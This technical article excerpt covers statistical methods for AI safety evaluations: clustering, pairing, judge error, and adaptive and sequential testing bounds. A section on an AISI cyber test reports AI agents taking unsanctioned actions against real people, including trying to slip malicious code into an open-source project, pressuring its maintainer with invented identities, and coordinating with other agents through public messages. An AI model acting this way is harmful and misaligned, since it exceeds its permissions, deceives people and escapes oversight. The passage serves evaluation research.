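Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each text passage, and MGSM contains the same school math problems in several languages. The last column of the table is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

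| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,900 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but nearly three times as many effective queries for estimating its average. For MGSM, with ten questions per group, the ratio implies a within-group correlation of $\rho \approx 0.28$.

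*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), a preprint, tests whether the formula can predict an evaluation's precision before it is run. The test used a small mathematics model and GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics problem into a template with many variants. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With 10 templates, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

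The correlation in this benchmark was 0.74, so by the formula those 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. The formula predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times that of the 100-template design, but the ratio measured on separate data was 3.5. The measured ratio is higher because the 100-template design draws a large share of the available templates without repeating any, which makes it more precise than independent draws would be. Qiu predicted the ratio almost exactly after allowing for this.

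Clustering was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Across public results from earlier systems, the correlation between tasks from the same repository was about 0.037. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 random ones. All these figures are for correct answers, and variants of a harmful request may be more or less strongly correlated. The correlation also differs between models, so an evaluator can't simply reuse a figure measured on other models.

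### When the transcript can't reveal its own clustering

Clustered standard errors need enough clusters to be reliable. Qiu also tested resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose, on GSM-Symbolic. With 10 templates, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench, the rate was 53% with two repositories and zero with one, because differences between repositories can't be measured from a single repository. Taking $\rho$ from earlier results and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly brought the rate back to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores.

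If a transcript has no failures, every score equals the average, so every product in the clustered formula is zero. The standard error is therefore also zero, whether the 1,000 queries came from 1,000 templates or from one. Evidence on how failures cluster then has to come from another model, an earlier version or a pilot test.

On small tests, the usual 95% interval can be too narrow even when the queries are independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a peer-reviewed ICML position paper, simulated 80,000 tests with between 3 and 100 questions. The usual interval, which assumes that average scores follow a normal distribution, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and it shrinks to a single point if the model passes or fails every question. In simulations with clustered questions, the version that adjusts for clustering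 also contained the true rate too rarely when there was little data. For independent pass-or-fail scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays wide enough when the model passes every question.

### Repeating a prompt or writing a new one

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. Suppose the evaluator uses $m$ prompts and collects $r$ answers to each. Let $B$ be the variance between the prompts' failure rates, and let $W$ be the average variance of the answers to a single prompt. The average score then has variance

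$$\frac1m\left(B + \frac Wr\right).$$

Repeating prompts reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, so $B = 1/12$ and $W = 1/6$. A second answer to each prompt cuts the variance by a third, but even unlimited repeats would cut it by only two thirds.

For a fixed number of queries, using new prompts is always at least as good as repeating old ones. In the same example, 1,000 queries spread over 100 prompts, with ten answers each, are as informative as 250 queries that each use a different prompt. Repeats make more sense when prompts take a lot of work to create, such as when experts have to write them or build a simulated network for each one.

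Repeating the prompts that failed also quickly shows whether a model with a 1% failure rate always fails on a few prompts or occasionally fails on all of them. Testing only new prompts can't distinguish these two cases.

### Putting the same prompts to two models

An evaluator often wants to know whether a new version of a model is less safe than the old one. The variance of the difference between two scores on one prompt is

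$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

If both versions find the same prompts difficult, the covariance is positive, and using the same prompts for both makes the comparison more precise.

Suppose the old version of a model fails on 10% of prompts and the new one on 12%. If each version gets separate prompts, detecting the difference with false positive and false negative rates of 5% takes about 5,300 queries per version. Suppose instead that both versions get the same prompts, and that they fail together on 8%, only the old one fails on 2%, and only the new one fails on 4%. The variance of the difference then falls from 0.196 to 0.060, and about 1,600 prompts are enough.

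In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a preprint from Meta, Wang (2025) measured how much giving two models the same prompts reduces the noise in comparing them, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the difference between the two models' scores had roughly the same variance as a single model's score, about half the variance it would have with separate prompts. Pairing also makes repeating each prompt more useful. Once the shared difficulty of the prompts cancels, most of the remaining noise typically comes from randomness in the answers, which repeats reduce.

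On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models with scores near 50% have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level if the evaluator uses neither pairing nor averaged answers. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. In a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the noise from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the noise from sampling answers. Averaging 36 answers per question would therefore reduce the smallest detectable difference to about a quarter of what it is with one answer. Wang does not correct for clusters, so the gains are probably less reliable on benchmarks whose questions come in groups.

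### Stratified sampling

Fixing the mix of prompts in advance creates another useful kind of dependence. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the input distribution into parts, such as topics, and takes a set share of queries from each. A random sample might happen to contain too many queries on difficult topics, and stratifying removes this source of variation.

Suppose a model fails on 40% of requests in one half of the request pool and never fails in the other half. If queries are drawn at random from the whole pool, the variance of each result is $0.2\times0.8 = 0.16$. If equal numbers are drawn from each half, the variance that matters is the average within the halves, $(0.24+0)/2 = 0.12$, so a quarter fewer queries give the same precision. If the failure rate in the first half is only 2%, the reduction shrinks to about 1%, because almost all the variation is then within the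 halves.

For rare failures, it helps more to sample the riskier half more heavily. If the evaluator knows that all failures lie there, 149 queries to that half reveal one with 95% probability, compared with 299 queries to the whole distribution. (The failure rate measured there has to be halved to give the overall rate.)

Qiu's experiments show that stratified sampling can make estimates more reliable but can also bias them. When samples of a mathematics benchmark contained only 12 of its 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time. When the mix of combinations was fixed, they contained it 99% of the time. On SWE-bench, taking five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a slightly smaller standard deviation than taking 40 random tasks. But it gave small repositories the same share as large ones, and choosing repositories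 with equal probability lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. A stratified sample therefore needs weights that match the distribution the conclusion is about.

### One judge for every answer

If one judge model scores every answer, a mistake it makes consistently affects the whole transcript. Suppose this shared error shifts the measured failure rate by an unknown amount with standard deviation $\tau$. The variance of the measured rate is then

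$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \tau^2.$$

More queries reduce the first term but not the second. If the true failure rate is 10% and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 1.38 points after 1,000 queries, 1.04 after 10,000 and 1.00 after a million.

The effective-number formula gives the same result if we treat the whole transcript as a single cluster. The correlation in this example is only about 0.0011, but with $c = n$ the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, or about 900. Comparing the scores with one another doesn't reveal the error, because every score shares it.

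The floor also limits how small a gap the test can detect. If the judge's error is normally distributed, keeping both error probabilities at 5% requires a gap of about $3.3\,\tau$. An evaluator with this judge can't reliably separate failure rates less than 3.3 percentage points apart, however many queries they run.

Searches for rare failures have the same problem. If there is a 10% chance that the judge always misses a certain kind of failure, an unsafe model that fails only in that way has at least a 10% chance of going undetected, however many queries are run. Conversely, a judge that wrongly fails one safe answer in a thousand makes a perfectly safe model appear to have a failure rate of 0.1%.

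People can measure the judge's error by rescoring a random sample of answers. If their scores are correct and the judge is wrong on 5% of answers, rescoring 2,000 answers gives an estimate of the net error with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, and it may not if both are language models with similar training. Comparing two models under the same judge cancels the judge's error only if its net error is the same for both.

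### Conversations with memory

In a multi-turn test, each answer can depend on everything said before, so the KL divergences of single answers no longer add up. The conditional form of the chain rule still holds:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_1) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_0\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_0(Y_i|Y_{<i})\,\big\|\,P_1(Y_i|Y_{<i})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of whole conversations with the safe and the unsafe model, and $Y_{<i}$ stands for the answers before turn $i$. Each term compares the two models after the same history and averages over the histories that the safe model produces.

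Suppose the two models behave identically for nine turns of pressure, but at the tenth, the safe model gives in 10% of the time and the unsafe one 50% of the time. The first nine turns provide no evidence, so one-turn conversations can't distinguish the models, however many the evaluator runs. The tenth turn provides an average of 0.368 nats of evidence when the model is safe. A verdict with both error rates at 5% takes an average of at least 2.65 nats in that case, so the evaluator needs an average of at least 7.2 ten-turn conversations.

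Averaging over histories matters when failures need a particular lead-up. Suppose the safe and unsafe models differ at the tenth turn only if the model has already agreed to some role-play. If the safe model agrees in 1% of conversations, each conversation provides on average a hundredth of the evidence it otherwise would, and the minimum rises to about 720 conversations.

A lower bound on the number of queries that relies on a cap on the information from each answer remains valid if the cap holds after every possible history, since $n$ answers then provide at most $n$ times the cap. Scarlett and Cevher prove a version of the information bound for inputs chosen using earlier answers, but it requires each answer to depend on the past only through the current input. A model with memory meets this condition if we count the whole conversation so far as the input. Scarlett and Cevher warn that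 the candidates may then no longer be equally likely given that input, because it already contains evidence about them. The next section covers dependence that comes from the evaluator's choice of the next input.

### 122 runs of a cyber test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it.

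The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. Dividing 19 by 122 would give 15.6%, but several actions within one run aren't separate evidence about how often runs go wrong. Seventeen of the actions came from nine runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval if runs are independent |
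|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall interval applies only to this mix of models. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to act this way, a split between them at least as uneven as this one would have a 2% probability by Fisher's exact test.

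But the runs were not fully independent. AISI reports that one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, and that later agents found and reused its accounts and files. Most of the actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by the intended route.

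Nobody can estimate the correlation reliably from one such chain of events. If the dependence halved the effective number of runs, the overall interval would widen to 3.6%–17.8%. If the first of the nine affected Mythos 5 runs had led to the other eight, each model would have one independent event, and the difference between them would no longer be good evidence that Mythos 5 is more prone to such actions.

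All 122 runs also took place on two simulated networks. For a claim about cyber tasks in general, each network is a cluster, so further runs on the same two would add little evidence.

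## How choosing queries from earlier answers changes the count

An evaluator who gets a suspicious answer usually follows it up, so the next query depends on the earlier answers. Choosing queries this way cuts the number needed from a thousand to ten in some problems and doesn't reduce it at all in others. The reduction depends on whether the evaluator can tell from the answers, including the ordinary passes, where to look next.

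### Why the choice of query reveals nothing

Let $X_i$ be the $i$th query, $Y_i$ its answer and $H_i$ the transcript before it. As before, $V$ is the number of the true candidate. The chain rule splits what the $i$th round adds into two parts:

$$I(V;X_i,Y_i\,|\,H_i) = I(V;X_i\,|\,H_i) + I(V;Y_i\,|\,X_i,H_i).$$

The evaluator picks $X_i$ using $H_i$, perhaps with the help of random numbers, and has no other information about which candidate is running. Given $H_i$, the choice of query therefore reveals nothing more about the model, so the first term is zero and only the answers provide information. If no answer can provide more than $C$ nats after any history, $n$ answers provide at most $nC$ nats, and Fano's inequality gives the same minimum number of queries as when they are fixed in advance.

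The cap on the information from each answer must hold "after any history", and earlier answers can make a query more informative. The 1,024 candidates that each pass their own weak prompt 45% of the time and every other prompt 55% of the time are an example. At the start, an answer provides only about 0.00002 nats. But once the evaluator has a suspect with a 50% chance of being the true candidate, a query to that suspect's prompt provides 0.00501 nats, about 250 times as much. Only the larger figure works as a cap throughout, and using it lowers the minimum from 300,000 queries to 1,181. A later calculation shows that this minimum is far too low, but raising it takes a different method.

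### Estimating many failure rates at once

The cap works well when every query is about equally informative. Wu and colleagues use it to prove that estimating a model's failure rates on $K$ overlapping groups of prompts takes on the order of $\ln K/\Delta^2$ queries, even with adaptive testing. The earlier round-number example had the same structure. The full argument for $K = 1{,}024$ and $\Delta = 0.1$ follows.

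1. Take $256\ln K$ prompts, rounded up to an even number, which makes 1,776. Draw 1,024 groups at random, each containing half of the prompts. Two groups share a quarter of all prompts on average. The chance that a given pair shares less than 3/16 or more than 5/16 of them is at most $2/K^4$, and there are fewer than $K^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair breaks these limits is below $1/K^2$. Some collection of groups must therefore satisfy all the limits, and the proof uses that one.
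2. Let candidate $j$ fail 55% of the time on prompts in group $j$ and 45% of the time on all others. Its failure rate is then 55% on group $j$ and between 48.75% and 51.25% on every other group.
3. Suppose that an evaluator can estimate all 1,024 rates to within $\Delta/16$, or 0.625 percentage points. The estimate for the true candidate's group is at least 54.375% and all the others are at most 51.875%, so the highest estimate identifies the candidate.
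4. An answer depends on the candidate only through whether the prompt is in its group. Let $\pi$ be the probability of this, given the transcript so far. The blend of the two possible coins is $(1-\pi)\Delta$ away from one of them and $\pi\Delta$ away from the other. Weighted by how likely each coin is, the squared distance averages $\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2$, which is at most $\Delta^2/4$. Dividing by $3/16$, as in the earlier $\chi^2$ bound, gives a cap of $4\Delta^2/3 = 0.0133$ nats for every prompt and every history.
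5. After $n$ queries, Fano's inequality puts the error probability at no less than

$$1 - \frac{\tfrac43 n\Delta^2 + \ln 2}{\ln K}.$$

Bringing this down to one in six, the level that Wu and colleagues use, takes at least 382 queries.

Step 4 differs from the published proof, which claims that the KL divergence from each coin to the blend is at most $4\Delta^2/3$. This is false for lopsided beliefs. At $\pi = 1\%$, the divergence from the 55% coin is 0.0197 nats. The average is still below the cap, because that coin has a weight of only 1%, so the theorem stands. (The published proof also requires each prompt to belong to between a third and two thirds of the groups. The argument never uses this. And its last line triples the cap for no apparent reason, which lowers the count to 128.)

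The exact cap of 0.00501 nats also holds for every $\pi$, because a flip of one of two fixed coins gives the most information about which coin it is when both are equally likely. The earlier minimum of 1,181 queries for 90% reliability therefore applies to adaptive tests too.

An evaluator can come within a constant factor of this bound by drawing prompts at random from the whole set, without adapting to earlier answers, because each answer then counts towards about half of the groups. Wu and colleagues prove that such a passive test needs on the order of $\ln(K/\eta)/\Delta^2$ queries.

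### Searching for a threshold

Suppose an evaluator can order 1,023 inputs, for example by conversation length, and the model passes every input up to some unknown point and fails every input after it. There are 1,024 possible thresholds, including the case where the model never fails. The evaluator tests the middle input first. A pass rules out the lower half of the possible thresholds, and a fail rules out the upper half. Repeating this on the thresholds that remain finds the right one in ten queries.

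An evaluator who has to choose all the queries in advance needs all 1,023, because two neighbouring thresholds differ on only one input and can't be told apart without it. Accepting a 10% chance of error only reduces the number to 921.

Most of the saving comes from adapting just once. The evaluator can first try every 32nd input, which takes 31 queries and leaves 32 possible thresholds, and then try the 31 inputs between those thresholds. This takes 62 queries in two batches, which may be preferable to ten queries run one after another if each query takes hours.

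All this relies on the ordering. If the model also fails on a few isolated inputs below the threshold, the search will probably miss them. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the model ever fails, the ordering means that one query to the last input is enough.

With noisy answers, the evaluator keeps a probability for each possible threshold, tries the input that splits the total probability in half, and updates. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, credit Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974) with the first sharp result. If the model fails with probability $\tfrac12-\tfrac\Delta2$ below the threshold and $\tfrac12+\tfrac\Delta2$ above it, the expected number of queries is at most

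$$\frac1C\left(\ln K + \ln\frac1\eta + \ln\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}\right),$$

where $C$ is again the most that one answer can reveal. With $K = 1{,}024$ and $\eta = 0.05$, a model that always passes below the threshold and always fails above it, but whose judge misreads one answer in ten, takes about 33 queries. Rates of 45% and 55% take about 2,020. A fixed design would need about 270 queries to each input in the second case, or more than 270,000 in total.

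Real failure rates probably rise gradually, in which case no method can find the exact point at which they cross 50%. Gretta and Price ask only for an input where the rate is close to the target, which can be any rate not too near 0 or 1. They show that the leading term is still $\ln K/C$, and that no algorithm can improve on it. In their experiments with a billion inputs, an ordinary binary search that repeats each query until the answer is clear needed 2.3 times as many queries as their method.

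### Why adapting doesn't help find a first failure

A hidden failure region offers no such guidance. As shown earlier, a test can't adapt before the first failure if safe models never fail. A fixed test that runs the same queries and answers "unsafe" after any failure does at least as well, so adaptive choice gains exactly nothing for a verdict within a given number of queries. (It still helps to stop at the first failure, which roughly halves the average number of queries to an unsafe model if the evaluator searches the places one by one.)

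Once a query hits the block of 1,001 failures from the earlier example with $2^{20}$ inputs, finding where the block starts is a threshold problem that takes ten more queries. A fixed design needs more than half a million queries to locate the block, because blocks that start one input apart differ in only two answers, and the design must query at least one of those two inputs for every such pair of blocks.

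| Task | Fixed in advance | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Find a threshold among 1,023 inputs | 1,023 | 10 |
| The same, with failure rates of 45% and 55% | more than 270,000 | about 2,020 on average |
| Detect a block of 1,001 failures | 1,047 | 1,047 |
| Find where the block starts | more than 520,000 | 1,057 |

The second row allows a 5% error probability, and the other rows require certainty.

If safe models sometimes fail, both passes and fails give some evidence, and an adaptive test can move on from a prompt as soon as its results look normal. When an unsafe model's failure rate differs from a safe model's on only one prompt among many, this typically reduces the number of queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The number of queries still grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

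### Chernoff's best mix of queries

When several kinds of query are informative, the evaluator has to decide how often to use each. Herman Chernoff solved this problem for long tests in *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959). Wald's test fixes the type of observation in advance, whereas Chernoff let the experimenter choose the next experiment after seeing earlier results.

The solution starts from an identity for the evidence in an adaptive transcript. Let $P_v^x$ be the distribution of candidate $v$'s answers to query $x$, and $N_x$ the number of times the evaluator uses $x$. The evaluator's rule for choosing queries cancels from the likelihood ratio, as the stopping rule did earlier. What remains is

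$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{transcripts of } v\,\|\,\text{transcripts of } v') = \sum_x \mathbb{E}_v[N_x]\;\mathrm{KL}(P_v^x\|P_{v'}^x).$$

Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, a preprint, shows that a whole family of classical limits begins with this identity, which also holds for tests that stop early. As in the bound for two models, a test with error probability $\eta$ needs the left-hand side to be at least $\mathrm{kl}(1-\eta,\eta)$, or 2.65 nats at $\eta = 0.05$. But now this has to hold for every wrong candidate $v'$ at once. The evaluator therefore wants the mix of queries that provides the most evidence against whichever wrong candidate it separates worst:

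$$D^*(v) = \max_w \min_{v'\ne v}\sum_x w(x)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_v^x\|P_{v'}^x), \qquad \mathbb{E}_v[n] \ge \frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\eta,\eta)}{D^*(v)},$$

where $w(x)$ is the share of queries that go to $x$. For a verdict, the minimum only includes candidates from the opposite class.

One example has two prompts, A and B, and three candidate models. The safe model fails 10% of the time on each prompt. One unsafe model has a weakness on A, where it fails 50% of the time, and the other has a weakness on B, where it fails 20% of the time.

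| True candidate | Fails on A | Fails on B | Best share for A | Minimum queries on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10% | 10% | 9% | 79 |
| Weak on A | 50% | 10% | 100% | 5.2 |
| Weak on B | 10% | 20% | 0% | 60 |

If the safe model is running, a query to A provides 0.368 nats of evidence against the model that is weak on A, and a query to B provides 0.0367 nats against the other one. The best mix makes both kinds of evidence grow at the same rate, so ten times as many queries go to B. Splitting the queries evenly would raise the minimum number of queries from 79 to 144.

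The best mix depends on which candidate is running, which the evaluator doesn't know at the start. Someone who kept to the safe model's mix throughout would need at least 57 queries on average to identify the model that is weak on A, eleven times the minimum. Chernoff's test avoids this by going through the same steps after every answer:

1. Find the candidate that makes the transcript so far most probable.
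2. Stop and name that candidate if the transcript is sufficiently more probable under it than under any other.
3. Otherwise, draw the next query at random from the best mix for that candidate.

Chernoff proved that this reaches the minimum as $\eta$ goes to zero when there are finitely many candidates. *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) extended the result to infinitely many. The original proof also requires every query to distinguish every pair of candidates. The example above doesn't meet this requirement, because the safe model and the one that is weak on B behave identically on A. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) removes the requirement by occasionally choosing a query uniformly at random, regardless of which candidate is leading.

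Engineers have since developed this work under the name active hypothesis testing, often with the aim of finding a faulty component. If only component $x$'s own test can show that it is faulty, and each such test provides $D_x$ nats, *Testing for Anomalies* (2020) gives the best rate in closed form:

$$D^* = \Bigl(\sum_x \frac1{D_x}\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

For the earlier problem of one biased prompt among 100, every $D_x$ is 0.0204, so $D^*$ is a hundredth of that and the minimum is again about 13,000 queries. Problems of this kind don't need the random draw in Chernoff's test. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) describes a simple deterministic test that matches Chernoff's as $\eta$ goes to zero and performs better at ordinary error rates.

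*Fixed-horizon Active Hypothesis Testing* (2019) shows that $D^*(v)$ also determines how quickly errors become rare when an evaluator has a fixed budget of $n$ queries, with the smallest achievable probability of misclassification falling roughly as $e^{-nD^*(v)}$.

### What the best mix leaves out

Chernoff's formula counts the queries needed to confirm a candidate once it is in the lead. It leaves out the queries needed to find that candidate, which are negligible only when $\eta$ is tiny. In the noiseless threshold problem, a single answer can rule out a wrong threshold completely, so $D^*$ is infinite and the formula gives a minimum of zero queries, although ten are needed.

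Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, prove a lower bound for the noisy threshold problem that includes both stages. Up to lower-order terms, the expected number of queries is at least

$$(1-\eta)\,\frac{\ln K}{C} + \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{D^*}.$$

The first term covers the search, as in Fano's inequality, and the second covers the confirmation. To confirm a threshold, the evaluator has to rule out its two neighbours. Each neighbour differs from it at only one input, so the best mix alternates between those two inputs. For rates of 45% and 55%, $D^*$ is then half of 0.0201 nats.

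With 1,024 possible thresholds and $\eta = 0.05$, the search takes about 1,310 queries and the confirmation about 300. The two are equal only when $\eta$ is about one in a million. For an evaluator with a long list of candidates and an ordinary error tolerance, the search therefore matters more than the mix that Chernoff's formula recommends.

### When the failure rates are unknown

The analysis so far assumes that the evaluator knows how each candidate behaves. More often, the evaluator wants to find which of several categories of request the model fails on most. Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines.

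*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) shows that the same max-min formula applies if the inner minimum runs over every set of failure rates under which a different category would be worst. Its Track-and-Stop method updates its estimates of the failure rates as answers arrive, keeps each category's share of the queries close to the best share for those estimates, and stops by Chernoff's rule. It also sends a few queries to every category, whatever the estimates are, so that misleading early answers can't keep it from finding the worst one. As $\eta$ goes to zero, the number of queries matches the lower bound.

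Suppose a model fails 30% of the time in one category, 20% in another and 1% in each of eight more. At $\eta = 0.05$, an evaluator who divides the queries evenly among the categories needs at least 1,980 queries on average. The best mix has about 85% of the queries in the two categories with the highest failure rates, which lowers the minimum to about 470. With only three categories, at rates of 30%, 20% and 20%, the best mix lowers the minimum by only about 2%.

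These results apply when evaluators can keep querying until they are sure. *Open Problem* (2023) lists the optimal method for a fixed number of queries as still unknown.

Practical tests use more queries than the limits require. Balsubramani measured the sources of the extra queries, using data that included the accuracies of trained models. When the task was to identify the best model, the largest share usually came from requiring the test to be reliable for every model in a class, which makes it more reliable than $\eta$ on most of them. Balsubramani notes that the estimate of this share is probably too high.

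### Lower bounds when the queries follow the truth

For the 1,024 candidates with one weak prompt each, Fano's inequality gave an adaptive minimum of only 1,181 queries. An adaptive evaluator is harder to analyze because it sends different queries to different models. If candidate 7 is running, the evaluator gradually concentrates on prompt 7. The identity for transcripts then involves the number of queries to prompt 7 when candidate 7 is running, which could be nearly all of them. The identity doesn't show how many queries the evaluator used on other prompts before concentrating on prompt 7.

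Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing every candidate with a null model, which behaves the same on every prompt. For example, suppose there are 100 prompts and the null model fails half the time on each. However an evaluator distributes 1,000 queries, at least one prompt will receive an average of ten or fewer when the evaluator is testing the null model. Two other models could differ from the null model only on that prompt, with one failing 55% of the time and the other 45%.

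When the null model answers the queries, the expected evidence against either biased model is at most $10 \times 0.00503 = 0.0503$ nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the distribution of each biased model's transcripts is within 0.159 of the null model's in total variation distance. The two biased models' distributions are therefore within 0.318 of each other, so for at least one of these models, the evaluator mistakes it for the other at least 34% of the time. We can derive this bound without working out which queries the evaluator would ask the biased models.

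Wu and colleagues prove this for failure rates on groups of prompts, provided that no group puts much more weight on rarely tested prompts than the evaluator's own queries do. They don't know whether this condition is necessary.

The interactive Fano method of Chen and colleagues applies the same idea to identification. Classical Fano compares each candidate's transcripts with the mixture of all candidates' transcripts, which is hard to calculate because it depends on everything the evaluator might do. Chen and colleagues allow any reference distribution to replace the mixture, and any of a large family of divergences to measure the difference. They first calculate how often the evaluator would name the right candidate if the transcript were drawn from the reference distribution, independently of the true candidate. A successful evaluator must be right much more often on real transcripts,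 and the average divergence between the real and reference transcripts limits how much more often it can be right.

For the 1,024 candidates, let the reference be a model that passes every prompt 55% of the time. Its transcripts contain no clue, so the evaluator names the right candidate with probability 1/1,024. With this model running, the $n$ queries add up to an average of $n/1{,}024$ per prompt, so the average divergence from the reference to a candidate is $0.0201\,n/1{,}024$ nats. To be right 90% of the time, the evaluator needs

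$$\frac{0.0201\,n}{1{,}024} \;\ge\; \mathrm{kl}\Bigl(\frac1{1{,}024},\,0.9\Bigr) = 2.29,$$

which gives about 117,000 queries, a hundred times the earlier minimum. The direction of the divergence is essential. Measured from the candidates to the reference, it depends again on queries that follow the truth, and the same calculation gives only 295.

By a normal approximation, a fixed design that gives every prompt the same number of queries needs roughly half a million queries. Adaptive testing can therefore reduce the count by at most a factor of five.

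### Two known candidates

Adapting to earlier answers hardly helps when there are only two candidates. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (Kazemi, Pensia and Jog, 2025) studies a setting in which each observation reaches the decision-maker through a restricted channel, such as a message of a few bits. In an AI evaluation, the channel might be a scoring rubric that reduces a long answer to "pass" or "fail". The evaluator can use one rubric throughout or pick each rubric after seeing the earlier scores.

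They prove that if $n_{\text{fixed}}$ observations are needed with the best single channel, then choosing channels adaptively still takes at least

$$\frac{n_{\text{fixed}} - 1}{4}$$

observations. The theorem limits the prior-averaged error, which must be at most a sixteenth of the prior probability of the less likely candidate. It also lets the evaluator choose a channel at random. The conference on learning theory COLT published a one-page abstract of the work in 2025, and the full proofs are in a preprint.

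The theorem also covers the choice of prompts if we treat each prompt as a channel that shows one of the many answers the model could have given. An evaluator who knows exactly how the safe and the unsafe model behave can therefore choose one mix of prompts at the start and keep to it, and will need at most about four times as many queries as one who chooses prompts based on earlier answers. Kazemi and colleagues point out that interaction reduces the count in other inference problems. In the example with prompts A and B, adding a third candidate was enough to make a fixed mix require eleven times as many queries for one of the models.

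## How choosing hypotheses after seeing results changes the count

An evaluator can pick queries based on earlier answers while still testing one fixed hypothesis about the model, but evaluators often change the hypothesis too. For example, an evaluator might notice in a transcript that many failures involve medical requests, hypothesize that the model fails more often on such requests, and then test that hypothesis on the same transcript.

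A guarantee such as "the measured rate is within five points of the true rate with 95% probability" applies to a hypothesis fixed before the evaluator runs any queries. For each such hypothesis, up to one transcript in twenty may be misleading. An evaluator who searches a transcript for whatever stands out tends to find the hypotheses for which that transcript is misleading. Adaptive querying avoids this problem because the evaluator chooses each new query before seeing its answer.

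A hypothesis here is a claim about one failure rate, such as the rate on one topic or for one version of the model. The number of hypotheses tested on the same $n$ queries is $m$. If the hypotheses concern different versions, each version answers all $n$ queries.

### A router that only looks safe

Suppose a developer has two models, and exactly one of them fails on each request. Nothing in the request shows which one will fail. A router sends each request to one of the models. No router can do better than guessing, so every router has a true failure rate of 50%.

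The developer tries 999 random routers on a test set of 2,120 requests and learns only whether each router's failure rate was above or below 50%. Even if the developer could see the exact scores and picked the best router, that router's measured failure rate would be about 46.5%, only 3.5 points below its true rate of 50%.

But the developer can also combine the routers. The developer reverses each router that failed on more than half of the test requests, then has all 999 vote on each request. After the reversals, a typical router picks the right model for 50.9% of the test requests. These small advantages add up across 999 votes, so the majority is right for about 71% of the test requests (by a normal approximation). The combined router therefore has a measured failure rate of about 29%, although it still fails on half of all new requests.

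For a router fixed in advance, the probability of an error this large is below $10^{-75}$, yet this developer gets one almost every time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes the same trick as an attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards.

### What 1,000 hypotheses cost

Hoeffding's inequality states that a failure rate measured on $n$ independent queries is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Here $\varepsilon$ is half the gap $\Delta$ that a verdict could resolve. For one hypothesis fixed in advance, setting this probability to $\eta$ gives

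$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

or 738 queries for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.05$.

With $m$ hypotheses fixed in advance, the probability that at least one measured rate is off is at most the sum of the $m$ separate probabilities. Allowing each hypothesis an error probability of $\eta/m$ therefore keeps the total at or below $\eta$, and it replaces $\ln(2/\eta)$ with $\ln(2m/\eta)$. For 1,000 hypotheses, the number of queries rises only to 2,120.

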